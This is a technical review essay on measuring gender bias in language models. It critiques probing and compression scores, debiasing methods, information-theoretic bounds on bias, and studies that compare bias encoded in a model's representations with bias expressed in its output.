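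Several of the paper's general statements do not match its figures. It states that every debiased model improved on at least two of the three benchmarks, but ADELE improved RoBERTa-base only on CrowS-Pairs. It also states that larger models store more gender information and that the benchmarks agree, but BERT-base has slightly higher final-layer compression than BERT-large, and BERT-large scores better on two of the three benchmarks. The figures do match the claim that RoBERTa-base is less biased than BERT-base, since RoBERTa-base has lower compression and better scores on all three benchmarks.

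They count a method as successful only if, at every layer, compression is no higher than in the untreated model and no higher than the random baseline plus δ. They call every method ineffective except augmentation in pretraining, but also write that no method eliminated gender information across all layers. Without a value for δ, it is unclear whether 11.98 passes. Their advice to debias during pretraining instead of afterwards rests mainly on the difference between 11.98 and 20.34.

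### Does the remaining bias sit in the classification layer?

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar then fine-tuned BERT-base, BERT-large and RoBERTa-base to predict the 28 occupations. Compression fell sharply, especially in the last layers, and was often below the random baseline, as Orgad and colleagues had found with RoBERTa. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar infer that much of the bias in fine-tuned models may originate in the classification layer, and advise developers to concentrate debiasing there.

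Their experiments do not test this inference because they did not measure bias in the predictions. Compression can also be high even when it is below the random baseline. The untrained RoBERTa of Orgad and colleagues scored 5.61, which means the probe needed only 0.18 bits per label, compared with 1 bit for the uniform code. A classifier can be biased with far less information about gender. In the simplest classifier of De-Arteaga and colleagues, the gap between male and female surgeons was only about 0.01 bits.

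The classification layer affects the bias. When Orgad and colleagues trained new layers on the same frozen model, balanced data gave a much lower gap correlation than the original data. But the layer can only use gender information that the representations contain, and the gaps narrowed when Iskander and colleagues removed this information from fine-tuned BERT. The bias therefore depends on both the layer and the representations, and a low compression does not show that it comes from only one of them.

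### How debiasing can hide bias from a measure

Intrinsic measures also disagree with one another. In *How Far Can It Go?*, Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) tested three debiasing methods on BERT-large and ALBERT-large: counterfactual augmentation in pretraining, SentDebias and Context-debias. Context-debias retrains a model so that the vectors of words like "nurse" are at right angles to those of gendered words. Kaneko and Bollegala presented it in the same 2021 paper as the orthogonal projection that Zakizadeh and Pilehvar tested.

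They measured bias with SEAT, using the vectors of individual words, and with a log-probability score, the same kind of comparison between "she" and "he" that Steed and colleagues used. They also trained a probe on words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother" and "king". They then tested it on stereotyped words like "nurse" and "engineer", in sentences that contained no gendered words. These are the results for BERT-large:

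| Method | SEAT effect size | Log-probability score | Probe accuracy on stereotyped words | Probe confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.675 | 1.301 | 78% | 0.20 |
| Context-debias | 0.260 | 1.650 | 62% | 0.16 |
| SentDebias | 1.675 | 0.514 | 76% | 0.02 |
| Augmentation in pretraining | 1.148 | 0.409 | 75% | 0.16 |

The probe's confidence is the average distance of its predicted probability from 0.5. Context-debias appears to succeed on SEAT and fail on the log-probability score, while SentDebias shows the opposite pattern. The same was true for ALBERT-large. Tokpo and colleagues conclude that each method can hide bias from some measures but not all, and that every measure can give misleading results for at least one method.

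Extractability and bias benchmarks disagree partly because a debiasing method may directly change the quantity a benchmark calculates. Context-debias makes vectors perpendicular, which brings the cosines in SEAT close to zero. In contrast, SentDebias left the SEAT effect size in BERT-large unchanged to three decimal places. This suggests that SEAT may have used vectors that SentDebias had not altered. If so, the two results describe different representations.

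The probe results for SentDebias show how gender information can become weaker without disappearing. Suppose the probe is equally confident about every word. Before debiasing, it assigns a probability of 0.70 to the gender it predicts and is right 78% of the time, so encoding the labels takes an average of 0.78 bits per label. After SentDebias, it assigns a probability of 0.52 and is right 76% of the time, so encoding takes 0.97 bits per label. By that measure, almost no information remains. But adjusting the probabilities to match the probe's 76% accuracy would reduce the average to 0.80 bits. A new classification layer can make the same adjustment by giving the weak signal more weight.

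For Context-debias, an accuracy of 62% may mean that very little gender information remains. The published list has 30 distinct male-typed words and 21 female-typed ones, so always answering "male" would be right 59% of the time if every word occurred equally often. Tokpo and colleagues compare the accuracies with 50% instead. They also report p-values as low as 10⁻⁹⁵ from a test against 100 random divisions of the words, but the test compares the real result with the average of the random ones, so running more random divisions makes any difference look more significant. It would be more informative to report the share of random divisions whose accuracy matches or exceeds the real one.

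None of the three methods clearly reduced the gender gap in predictions on its own. For the seven most female and seven most male occupations in Bias in Bios, the untreated BERT-large had an average true-positive-rate gap of 0.135, compared with 0.140 for Context-debias and 0.132 for each of the other two methods. The standard deviations were 0.02 to 0.03. Combining augmentation in pretraining with gender-swapped copies of the biographies gave the lowest gap, 0.116, which is still within one standard deviation of the original.

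A second downstream measure changed much more. Tokpo and colleagues swapped the gendered words in each test biography and measured how far the predicted probabilities moved. The average change was 0.051 for the untreated model and 0.007 with SentDebias. With SentDebias, words like "she" had almost no effect on the predictions, but the gap between women and men was nearly unchanged, so most of it must come from other differences between the biographies.

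Steed and colleagues applied the log-probability score to models treated with SentDebias. Tokpo and colleagues object that this score is a poor fit for SentDebias, because the method mainly changes gendered words, not stereotyped ones. But when they reversed the score to predict the stereotyped word from the gendered one, SentDebias still had the lowest value in both models.

### Why debiasing can make a shortcut easier to extract

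In Mendelson and Belinkov's experiments, the features that debiasing made more extractable were shortcuts in language tasks, unrelated to gender. In natural language inference, for example, a model is given two sentences and must predict whether the first implies the second. Many models predict that it does whenever the second sentence appears word for word inside the first. This shortcut fails when the first sentence is "The nurse beside the surgeon smiled" and the second is "The surgeon smiled".

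The debiasing methods first train a weak model that relies on such shortcuts. The main model then learns mostly from the examples for which the shortcut does not give the answer. Mendelson and Belinkov trained a linear probe to recognise whether a pair of sentences had the misleading feature, and measured compression with the online code. On MNLI, a standard inference dataset, they obtained these results:

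| BERT model | Compression | Accuracy where the shortcut fails |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | – |
| Pretrained | 1.9 | – |
| Fine-tuned normally | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| Fine-tuned with the most successful debiasing method | 4.7 | 57.6% |

The model that relied least on the shortcut was also the one from which it was easiest to extract. Gradually strengthening one of the debiasing methods raised compression further. Probe results for nine general properties of language, such as tense and sentence length, differed little from those after ordinary fine-tuning, so the increase was fairly specific to the shortcut.

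Across all the datasets and shortcuts, the seven correlations between compression and successful debiasing ranged from −0.26 to 0.76, and six were positive. Each is based on only six to eight models, and none is significant at the 5% level if each model counts as one data point. The experiment with increasing strength is better evidence because it keeps the method and the data the same.

A plausible explanation is that a model has to detect a misleading pattern to treat it differently. Mendelson and Belinkov point out that higher extractability is not necessarily bad, since information about negation, for instance, can help a model interpret a sentence correctly. But they worry that debiasing might also make social biases more extractable. The evidence for gender is mixed. Orgad and colleagues found that oversampling raised compression and scrubbing lowered it, and the clearest changes in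 Zakizadeh and Pilehvar's experiments were reductions.

### Factual gender and stereotype

All of the gender compression scores for the biographies are open to the objection that a model represents the text accurately when it represents a person called "she" as a woman. De-Arteaga and colleagues took the gender labels from the pronouns. A probe on unscrubbed biographies therefore predicts a label that is already in the text, and a compression of 23 mostly shows that the model encodes it.

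Limisiewicz and Mareček (2022), in *Don't Forget About Pronouns*, separate factual gender, which is part of a word's grammar or meaning, from gender bias, which is a correlation between a word and a gender. Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025), in *Dual Debiasing*, illustrate the difference with two unfinished sentences. In "The salesperson laughed because", nothing indicates a gender, so a strong preference for "he" is a stereotype. In "The king laughed because", "he" is correct. A model also needs factual gender to name the first woman to win a Nobel Prize, or to choose between the German words for a female and a male doctor.

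Zakizadeh and Pilehvar subtract the random baseline, but this does not resolve the objection. During pretraining, a model learns that "she", "her" and "Mrs" go together, which random weights cannot represent. A model that had learned this perfectly but had no stereotypes about any occupation would probably still have compression well above the baseline, and would then count as biased under their definition.

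Zakizadeh and Pilehvar argue that a model could use any gender information it encodes, and that predicting an occupation requires none. This argument is reasonable for a system that only sorts biographies, but weaker for a general-purpose encoder that may also be used for translation or answering questions. For such an encoder, high compression indicates a possible risk in some tasks and a necessary ability in others.

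Benchmarks can also have the opposite fault and reward a model for losing factual information about gender. *DiFair* (Zakizadeh, Miandoab and Pilehvar, 2023) was designed to detect this. It separately scores sentences that imply a gender, where a model should clearly prefer that gender, and neutral sentences, where it should not prefer either. The 2025 study reports only the neutral score, on which a model that could not distinguish "he" from "she" would do very well. BERT-large with dropout in pretraining has the highest neutral score, 91.09, but its StereoSet score fell from 63.99 to 54.95. It may have lost some useful knowledge, and its score on the gendered sentences would help to show whether it did.

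Stereotypes and factual gender are hard to separate inside a model. Limisiewicz and colleagues edited the weights of Llama 2 13B to remove stereotypes and keep factual gender. They found that factual gender was concentrated in relatively few dimensions of the representations, while stereotypes were spread over many. In each of the twelve layers they edited, the method erased about 99% of the covariance with stereotypes, but also 54% to 69% of the covariance with factual gender. The influence of stereotypes on the choice between "he" and "she" fell by 51%, and the influence of factual gender fell by 36%. Their mathematical guarantee that factual gender stays intact requires the two signals to be conditionally independent and to occupy perpendicular directions, and they consider conditional independence unlikely in practice.

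Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, reached a similar result with individual neurons. They identified the 50 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that contributed most to stereotyped answers and switched them off. This lowered the average probability of the stereotypical answer from 67.7% to 47.0%, but it also lowered the average probability of the correct answer to factual prompts from 91.5% to 79.9%. A benchmark that contains only stereotypes would not measure the drop on factual prompts, so the intervention would look like a success.

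### How a probe could separate them

A probe can measure stereotypes separately from factual gender, even if a debiasing method cannot remove only the stereotypes. The simplest way is to remove factual gender from the input, as Orgad and colleagues did on WinoBias by masking the pronouns. Pretrained RoBERTa had far lower compression there than on the biographies. Tokpo and colleagues also tested their probe only on sentences without gendered words. Another advantage of their design is that the probe never trains on the stereotypes, so it finds them only if the model represents "nurse" somewhat like "mother".

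Another way is to set the two signals against each other. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, trained a Dutch BERT model from scratch and used a linear classifier to find the direction that separates female from male words in its vectors. They then measured where occupation words fall along this direction in sentences such as "Zij is een loodgieter" ("She is a plumber"). A model that fully uses the pronoun should place "loodgieter" on the female side in this sentence. The position matched the pronoun far more often when the pronoun fitted the occupation's gender stereotype. Occupation words that Dutch uses for both genders tended to stay on the male side, even after "she".

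Klein and colleagues report accuracy, but the same design works in bits. Suppose that a probe trained on words like "mother" and "king" gives the gender of the pronoun these invented probabilities:

| Sentence | Model A | Bits | Model B | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is a nurse | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.755 | 0.41 |
| He is a surgeon | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.755 | 0.41 |
| He is a nurse | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.755 | 0.41 |
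| She is a surgeon | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.755 | 0.41 |

Both models need an average of 0.41 bits per label, so their ordinary description lengths are equal. But in model A, transmitting the person's gender takes 0.66 more bits when it contradicts the occupation's stereotype than when it matches, while in model B it takes the same number in both cases. The average measures how easily factual gender can be extracted, and the difference measures how far a stereotype interferes with it. A model that encoded gender correctly from every pronoun, without stereotypes, would have a low average and no difference.

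Such a test needs equal numbers of all four combinations, so that the pronoun does not reveal the occupation's stereotype. It also needs many occupations, because a few unusual words could otherwise determine the result. Testing an untrained copy of the network would show how much of the extra difficulty comes from the architecture.

Biographies require a different approach because their wording varies freely. The researcher could first remove the names and gendered words, then compare two description lengths for the gender labels, one with the probe given only the person's true occupation and one with it given both the occupation and the representation. The difference would be the number of bits that the representation saves beyond the occupation. Controlling for occupation matters because occupation alone can reveal gender. If 80% of nurses are women and 80% of surgeons are men, a representation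 that contained only the occupation would allow a compression of up to 1.39.

The remaining bits would measure clues such as "midwife" or "children", which can differ between women and men in the same occupation. Some of these clues are facts about a person's work, so this score would still not be a pure measure of stereotypes, but it would no longer count a model's encoding of the meaning of "she" as bias.

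### What binary labels leave out

All of these gender probes use two labels. Orgad and colleagues call this a major limitation of their study and describe it as trans-exclusive, while Tokpo and colleagues attribute their choice to the available datasets. The limitation also affects the idea of factual gender, since Bias in Bios, for example, has no label for someone whose biography uses "they". *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) points to research in linguistics and social science that treats gender as a matter of degree and context, which does not fit a binary label either.

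A probe that uses only these two labels misses some of the ways a model can fail at factual gender. *MISGENDERED* (2023) tested whether models use a person's pronouns correctly after being told what they are. With newly coined pronouns, three models of six to seven billion parameters were right between 6.7% and 16.5% of the time. Two worked examples raised this to between 30.4% and 51.6%. Accuracy for "they" varied much more, from 33.4% for GPT-J to 94.2% for OPT. These models are several generations old, but a two-label probe would miss the same failure in a new one.

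Some measures of bias leave out "they" even when a model uses it. Limisiewicz and colleagues calculate their score as the probability of "he" minus that of "she". A model that gives each pronoun 45% and one that gives each 5%, with most of the rest going to "they", would both score zero. Veloso and Schütze avoid this problem by recording the probability of a neutral answer separately, although the genders in their dataset are still only female and male.

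Description length can handle any number of labels, but adding a third does not solve the problem if few people in the data have it. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 biographies are of non-binary people. A probe that gives every biography a 0.5% chance of being in this group, and otherwise always tells women from men, needs about 45 bits for all the labels once trained. A uniform code for three labels needs 1,585 bits, so the compression is about 35. This is higher than any score that Zakizadeh and Pilehvar quote, even though the probe cannot identify any non-binary person. Reporting bits per label separately for each group would reveal the failure, because those five labels take 7.6 bits each and the others less than 0.01.

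## Whether models use the gender information they encode

Description length measures what a new classifier could learn about gender from a model's representations, not how the existing classifier uses that information. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) raised this objection to probes in general. Information theory can partly answer whether the existing classifier uses the information, because the amount of gender information in a representation sets an upper limit on some kinds of bias in the predictions.

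### An upper limit on bias

As before, Z is a person's gender, Y the true occupation, h the representation and R = g(h) the prediction. The chain rule splits the information that h and R jointly carry about gender in two ways:

I(h,R;Z) = I(h;Z) + I(R;Z|h) = I(R;Z) + I(h;Z|R)

The classification layer receives only h, so R reveals nothing about gender to someone who already knows h, and I(R;Z|h) = 0. Since I(h;Z|R) cannot be negative, it follows that

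I(R;Z) ≤ I(h;Z)

The same steps among people with the same true occupation give

I(R;Z|Y) ≤ I(h;Z|Y)

This is the data-processing inequality applied to a classifier, and it limits how far the predictions can depart from independence and separation. Neither limit would hold if the classifier also received the person's first name as a separate input, because information about gender could then reach R without passing through h.

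Suppose h consists of two bits. One gives the person's gender and is always right. The other indicates whether the person is a nurse or a surgeon, and is right 70% of the time for both genders. The test set has equal numbers of female nurses, male nurses, female surgeons and male surgeons, so both limits are 1 bit. Two developers train a classification layer on these representations.

The first uses balanced data, in which gender does not help to predict the occupation, so the most accurate layer follows the occupation bit. The second uses data in which 80% of the women are nurses and 80% of the men are surgeons. When the two bits point to different occupations there, gender is right 63% of the time. The most accurate layer therefore always follows gender, and labels every woman a nurse and every man a surgeon. On the test set, the two layers give these results:

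| Training data for the layer | Accuracy | Independence (bits) | Separation (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| Split 80/20 | 50% | 1 | 1 |

One classifier is unbiased and the other is as biased as possible, although the representations and their description length are identical. If the first developer published the model as debiased, the debiasing would be superficial, since retraining the layer on the second dataset would produce the second classifier.

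The limit is often too high to be informative. In a balanced set of biographies that contain "she" or "he", the representations carry the full bit about gender, which is the most any prediction could carry. The limit is useful when a developer has removed gender from h. *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models* (2019) gives a short proof that if I(h;Z) is zero, every classifier trained on h satisfies independence.

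Removing most of the gender information can still leave a large difference in predictions. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (Gupta, Ferber and colleagues, 2021) proves that I(h;Z) also limits the difference between the rates at which two groups receive a prediction, but this limit shrinks much more slowly than the information. With equal numbers of women and men, a classifier can label women as nurses up to 37 percentage points more often than men when I(h;Z) is 0.1 bits, up to 12 points at 0.01 bits, and up to 4 points at 0.001 bits.

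Removal also has a cost. Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks*, derive the inequality

I(h;Y) ≤ I(h;Z) + H(Y|Z)

The information a representation holds about occupation cannot exceed the information it holds about gender plus the uncertainty about occupation that remains once gender is known. With the 80/20 split, a representation without gender information can therefore hold at most 0.722 of the 1 bit needed to identify the occupation. Li and colleagues also tested six removal methods on photographs of faces, using training data in which sex perfectly predicted blond hair. None of the methods reduced the information about sex in the network's features by more than about 3.5%.

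### Why sufficiency has no such limit

A classifier that answers "nurse" for everyone satisfies independence and separation perfectly, but it can still violate sufficiency. Its predictions say nothing about anyone's occupation, so gender reveals as much about occupation as it did before:

I(Y;Z|R) = I(Y;Z)

With the 80/20 split, this is 0.278 bits, even if h contains no information. *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition* (Hamman and Dutta, 2024) gives a similar example about hiring. If the true label matches a person's group 90% of the time and the prediction is independent of the group, the violation of sufficiency is 0.53 bits.

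Rearranging the identity that links the three criteria shows where the limit breaks down:

I(Y;Z|R) = I(R;Z|Y) + I(Y;Z) − I(R;Z)

The violation of sufficiency can therefore be as large as I(h;Z|Y) + I(Y;Z), and removing gender from the representation affects only the first term. On a balanced test set, such as the one Orgad and colleagues used, I(Y;Z) is zero, so I(h;Z|Y) alone again limits the violation. On data with the usual gender imbalances between occupations, removing all gender information from the representation could increase the violation.

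### A linear probe gives a weaker guarantee

These limits apply to Shannon's mutual information, but most studies measure usable information, in this case what a linear probe can extract. The difference matters because the data-processing inequality does not generally hold for usable information, as Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) show in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*.

In the earlier toy case, where a person is a woman exactly when two numbers differ, a linear probe extracts 0 bits about gender. Suppose there are four occupations, one for each combination of the numbers. A linear layer with four outputs can then predict the occupation from the two numbers. Each occupation contains only women or only men, so the prediction carries 1 bit about gender, although the linear probe extracted none from the same representation.

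Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a classifier with two classes cannot recover the hidden attribute in this way, under certain restrictions on the predictors. Bias in Bios has 28 classes, so the proof does not cover it. The predicted occupations may therefore still contain gender information even when a linear probe finds none in the biographies' representations.

### Measuring the flow of gender information

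The inequality compares only the representation with the prediction. In *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021) measured how much information each neuron in a network carries about a protected attribute. They wanted to answer a question from neuroscience, whether observing a circuit can show where to intervene in it, and used artificial networks because suitable brain recordings are rare.

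If X(V) is the activation of neuron V, its gender flow is

F(V) = max over S of I(Z; X(V) | X(S))

where S can be any set of other neurons in the same layer, including the empty set. The condition on S is there to catch information that neurons carry only jointly. In the toy case, each number reveals 0 bits about gender by itself but 1 bit to someone who knows the other, so both have a flow of 1 bit. For the connection from a neuron to the next layer, Venkatesh and colleagues multiply the neuron's flow by the size of the connection's weight, a step they describe as heuristic.

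They estimate these quantities by training classifiers to predict the protected attribute from the activations. If the two groups are equally large and a classifier has accuracy a, then

I(Z;X) ≥ 1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

An accuracy of 80% implies at least 0.278 bits of information about gender, and 90% implies at least 0.531. If one neuron allows 80% accuracy and adding a second raises it to 90%, the estimated information in the second neuron, given the first, is the difference, 0.253 bits. This estimate is not a bound, because it is a difference between two lower bounds. It can also be negative, in which case it is set to zero.

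To test the measure, Venkatesh and colleagues deleted one connection at a time and recorded the change in the output's bias, meaning its dependence on the protected attribute. They trained 100 networks for each design. One task used synthetic data, and another used US census records, with income as the label and sex as the protected attribute. A third used handwritten digits, where the "protected attribute" was whether the digit was even or odd. A negative correlation means that deleting connections with more flow reduced bias by more:

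| Task | Hidden layers | Correlation of flow with change in bias, earliest connections first |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | 1 layer of 3 neurons | −0.47, −0.03 |
| Census records | 1 layer of 3 neurons | −0.52, −0.18 |
| Census records | 2 layers of 3 neurons | −0.62, −0.48, −0.10 |
| Handwritten digits | 5 layers of 6 neurons | −0.04, −0.09, −0.04, 0.03, 0.12 |

Flow was a moderate predictor in the early layers of very small networks. Even the strongest correlation, −0.62, accounts for only 38% of the variation. In the network with five hidden layers, flow predicted almost nothing. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that a single connection has little influence in a network of that size. The estimator may also have contributed to the weak result, because for the digits they used a faster correlation-based method that had given erratic results on the synthetic data.

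Weakening several connections or neurons at once worked better. On the synthetic data, targeting those with a high ratio of bias flow to label flow lowered bias by almost 10 percentage points and accuracy by only 2. On the census records, this strategy gave a better trade-off between bias and accuracy than weakening the same number at random.

Even an exact measurement of information flow would not guarantee a correct prediction of how deleting a neuron changes the bias. A neuron may carry a lot of gender information but have no effect on the next layer because its outgoing weights are zero. Another neuron may carry no gender information but act as a switch that lets a different neuron's gender information through, so deleting it changes the bias. Venkatesh and colleagues give both counterexamples and warn against using the method to make real systems fair.

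The calculation also becomes impractical for large networks. A layer of three neurons has four possible sets S for each neuron, while BERT-base, whose vectors have 768 numbers, would have 2⁷⁶⁷ for each.

### Information decomposition and transformers

Another way to refine the measurement is partial information decomposition, which separates the information that two variables have about a third into four parts. Hamman and Dutta apply it to the gender information in the prediction and the true occupation. Some of it may be only in the prediction, some only in the occupation, and some in both. The fourth part, called synergy, is available only to someone who knows both variables. The fairness quantities are sums of these parts:

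- Independence: the part only in the prediction plus the shared part.
- Separation: the part only in the prediction plus the synergy.
- Sufficiency: the part only in the true occupation plus the synergy.

Researchers disagree about how to define the parts in general, but because none can be negative, the three nurse-and-surgeon cases from the start have only one possible solution:

| Case | Only in prediction | Only in occupation | Shared | Synergy |
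|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations split 80/20, no errors | 0 | 0 | 0.278 | 0 |
| Occupations balanced, stereotyped errors | 0.278 | 0 | 0 | 0.118 |
| Occupations split 80/20, predictions evened out | 0 | 0.278 | 0 | 0.118 |

The first two classifiers' predictions each carry 0.278 bits of information about gender. The decomposition shows that the true occupation accounts for all of this information in the first classifier and none of it in the second. Hamman and Dutta's own simulations used the census records, not text.

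Studies have applied the decomposition to language models, but to answer other questions. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) examines what a model retains after training meant to make it forget, and notes that the shared part is hard to define and compute. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) studies reasoning, and *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) studies how components of a model carry information jointly. No published work appears to have used the decomposition, or the flow measure of Venkatesh and colleagues, to follow gender through a transformer. *Locating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) traces what it calls "bias information flow" by changing a model's activations, but does not measure the flow in bits.

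### Removing gender from a working model

Most research on transformers takes the more direct approach of changing the model and observing the effect. *Amnesic Probing* proposed removing a property from the representations and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. It removed the property with INLP, the linear projection method introduced earlier. The experiments showed that a model may not rely on a property even if a probe can predict it very accurately.

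Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues also removed gender from the question and document vectors in their dense retrievers before matching them. Scores fell on questions about women or men but not on neutral ones, and the gap between the two genders stayed the same.

Using gender information is different from treating the genders unequally. A retriever has to use gender to answer a question about the first female prime minister of Finland, but doing so does not by itself put either gender at a disadvantage.

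It is uncertain how much gender information INLP left behind. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues describe the remaining compression of 1.4 as nearly none. Taken literally, that figure means the representations still save 0.29 bits per label compared with a uniform code. But if their calculation divides bits by nats, as Orgad and colleagues' may, a probe that had learned nothing would also score about 1.4.

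INLP can also remove too much. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared removing a chosen property from BERT with removing a similar amount of random information. With INLP, removing the property did not consistently do more harm than the random removal, so the damage could not be attributed to the property. With mean projection and LEACE, which are more targeted, removing the property did consistently more harm. This criticism applies less to the retriever study, because general damage should also have lowered the scores on its neutral questions.

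Later work has looked for the parts of a retriever that respond to gender. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (2026) examined attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information between words. It compared the scores of documents that differed only in whether they used male, female or neutral terms. Replacing the output of the relevant heads with its average reduced the differences between scores, except for the largest differences between gendered and neutral versions. Those arose when the neutral term also appeared in the question, so they seem to have come from word matching rather than gender.

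Removing gender information can make bias worse. Translation into Italian, Spanish or French often requires a gendered form, and the context may contain cues to which one is right. *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (2026) identified the attention heads that respond to these cues in three translation models. Switching off fewer than 3% of all heads often changed a correct feminine form to a masculine one. Without the cues, the models relied on the associations they had learned, so correct forms that contradicted a stereotype changed more often than those that matched one.

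### Encoded and expressed bias on the same prompts

In *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026) measured bias in a model's representations and in its output on the same prompts, which avoided the mismatched test data of earlier comparisons. They tested the open instruction-following models Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B.

Each prompt combines a neutral description of a person with a profession, as in "My friend is a nurse". The prompts use six descriptions and fourteen professions, from secretary and librarian to firefighter and electrician. Other prompts concern sports, which also have gender stereotypes. Prompts about months, languages, diseases and colours serve as controls. No prompt states a gender, so a high score cannot come from a pronoun in the text. This avoids the main objection to probing biographies.

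To measure expressed bias, they had the model continue each prompt ten times, which gives sixty texts per profession. A larger Llama model labelled each text as female, male or neutral from explicit signs such as pronouns. The score for a profession is

bias = (female texts − male texts) / all texts

which runs from −1 to 1. Polarisation, the score for the whole set of professions, is the average distance of these scores from their mean, adjusted for the size of the mean. It is zero if the model treats all professions alike, even if it makes every worker male.

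To measure encoded bias, they found a gender direction at each layer from pairs such as "woman" and "man" or "she" and "he". They averaged the differences between the paired vectors, adjusted for how much the differences varied, and scaled the result to length 1. They calculated each profession's encoded score by projecting its prompts' vectors, taken at the last word or word piece, onto this direction and averaging the results. The encoded polarisation is the spread of these scores across professions divided by the average length of the vectors. For comparison, they calculated the same quantity for 200 random directions.

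Encoded polarisation is a geometric measure rather than a number of bits. It describes where professions lie relative to gendered words, but not how reliably anyone could predict gender from their positions. Stretching all of a model's vectors along the gender direction would raise it, although an ideal linear probe could extract no more information than before.

Before debiasing, encoded polarisation was well above the random reference for professions and sports, and close to it for the control topics. The rank correlation between encoded and expressed scores was high for professions from the earliest layers onward, and near zero for the controls. Earlier studies had found weak correlations, and Bouchouchi and colleagues suggest that those studies' mismatched prompts and datasets may explain the difference.

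This correlation, like the one reported by Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem, compares associations within one model rather than across models, so the contrast is less direct than it appears. It also rests on only fourteen professions. With so few, an observed correlation of 0.8 would be compatible with a true value from roughly 0.45 to 0.94. Pooling female-typed and male-typed jobs may also inflate the correlation, as in the prompting experiments.

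### What the gender direction does

Bouchouchi and colleagues therefore also removed the gender direction from the model while it was writing. For each vector h and gender direction v, they calculated

new h = h − (h · v) v

at every layer and for every word or word piece. In Llama, polarisation for professions fell from 0.44 to 0.08. This is much better evidence than the correlation that the model uses the direction when it writes about professions.

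This result is weaker evidence that the direction specifically carries stereotypes. Because the researchers built it from words like "woman" and "she", removing it may also impair the model's ability to write about gender correctly. A model that chose pronouns at random, or avoided them, would have low polarisation too. Veloso and Schütze give a reason to suspect such side effects. They searched Llama 3.1 8B for circuits, which are small sets of internal connections that reproduce most of a model's behaviour on a task. The circuit for guessing the gender of stereotyped subjects, such as "the nurse", also fully reproduced the model's performance on prompts that stated a pronoun.

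Two further checks would make the ablation easier to interpret. The first is to remove a random direction at every layer in the same way. Bouchouchi and colleagues used random directions as a reference for the encoded scores, but report no such control for the ablation. The second is to test whether the altered model still continues a sentence about a king with "he".

### Debiasing by fine-tuning

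Bouchouchi and colleagues last fine-tuned the models to reduce gender bias, using more than 12,000 examples adapted from datasets such as WinoBias, CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet and BBQ. Expressed bias fell substantially, though less in Mistral than in the other two models. General ability hardly changed. Llama's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, was 0.501 before fine-tuning and 0.506 after.

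After fine-tuning, the encoded associations were weaker but still above the random reference. The fine-tuned model's encoded scores correlated with the bias that the original model had expressed, about as strongly as the original model's own encoded scores did. A prompt could make the model express the suppressed associations again. Bouchouchi and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning mainly controls whether the model expresses its associations and does not remove them.

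Their expressed score may overstate how much the model's behaviour changed, because it treats neutral texts the same as an even mix of women and men. Llama's score for electricians went from −0.90 to −0.17. In a set of sixty texts, 54 male and 6 neutral ones would give −0.90, and 10 male and 50 neutral ones would give −0.17. Given only the published scores, Llama could be mentioning gender less often but still making every electrician male when it does.

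Mutual information can separate these two effects. Suppose that nurses follow the same pattern with women in place of men. The mutual information between a text's label (female, male or neutral) and which of the two professions it describes would fall from 0.90 to 0.17 bits, but it would remain at 1 bit among the texts that mention a gender. Bouchouchi and colleagues report that texts became more neutral after fine-tuning, so publishing both figures would show how much of the improvement comes from avoiding gender.

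This would also help explain their results on more realistic tasks. Fine-tuning reduced Llama's polarisation from 0.28 to 0.08 in short reading texts for learners of English, but did not reduce it in bedtime stories. In the sample outputs, a reading text introduces a librarian called Emily before fine-tuning, but explains in general terms what a librarian does afterwards. A story usually needs a particular character, and the fine-tuned model's story about a nurse has a heroine called Emma. A few samples cannot establish the cause, but they are consistent with the model having learned to avoid gender where the task permits it.

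*Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) found that social biases in general also depend on the task in commercial models. Safety training suppressed stereotypes in tasks formatted like a bias test but not in others. On a scale where about 0.5 is neutral and higher values are more stereotypical, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.156 on question answering, strongly against the stereotypes. Grok 4.1 averaged more than 0.82 across tasks and rarely refused to answer. The study attributes the contrast to safety training, although models from different companies also differ in pretraining data and architecture.

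A model's output can also contradict the gender it encodes. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) studied models that process both images and text. For some jobs, the representations in the middle layers lean female, but the signal collapses in the late layers and the model's answer is male. In one of the models, Qwen2-VL-7B, removing a gender direction at layer 16, where the female signal peaks, showed that this signal affects the output. The paper does not identify which later components suppress it.
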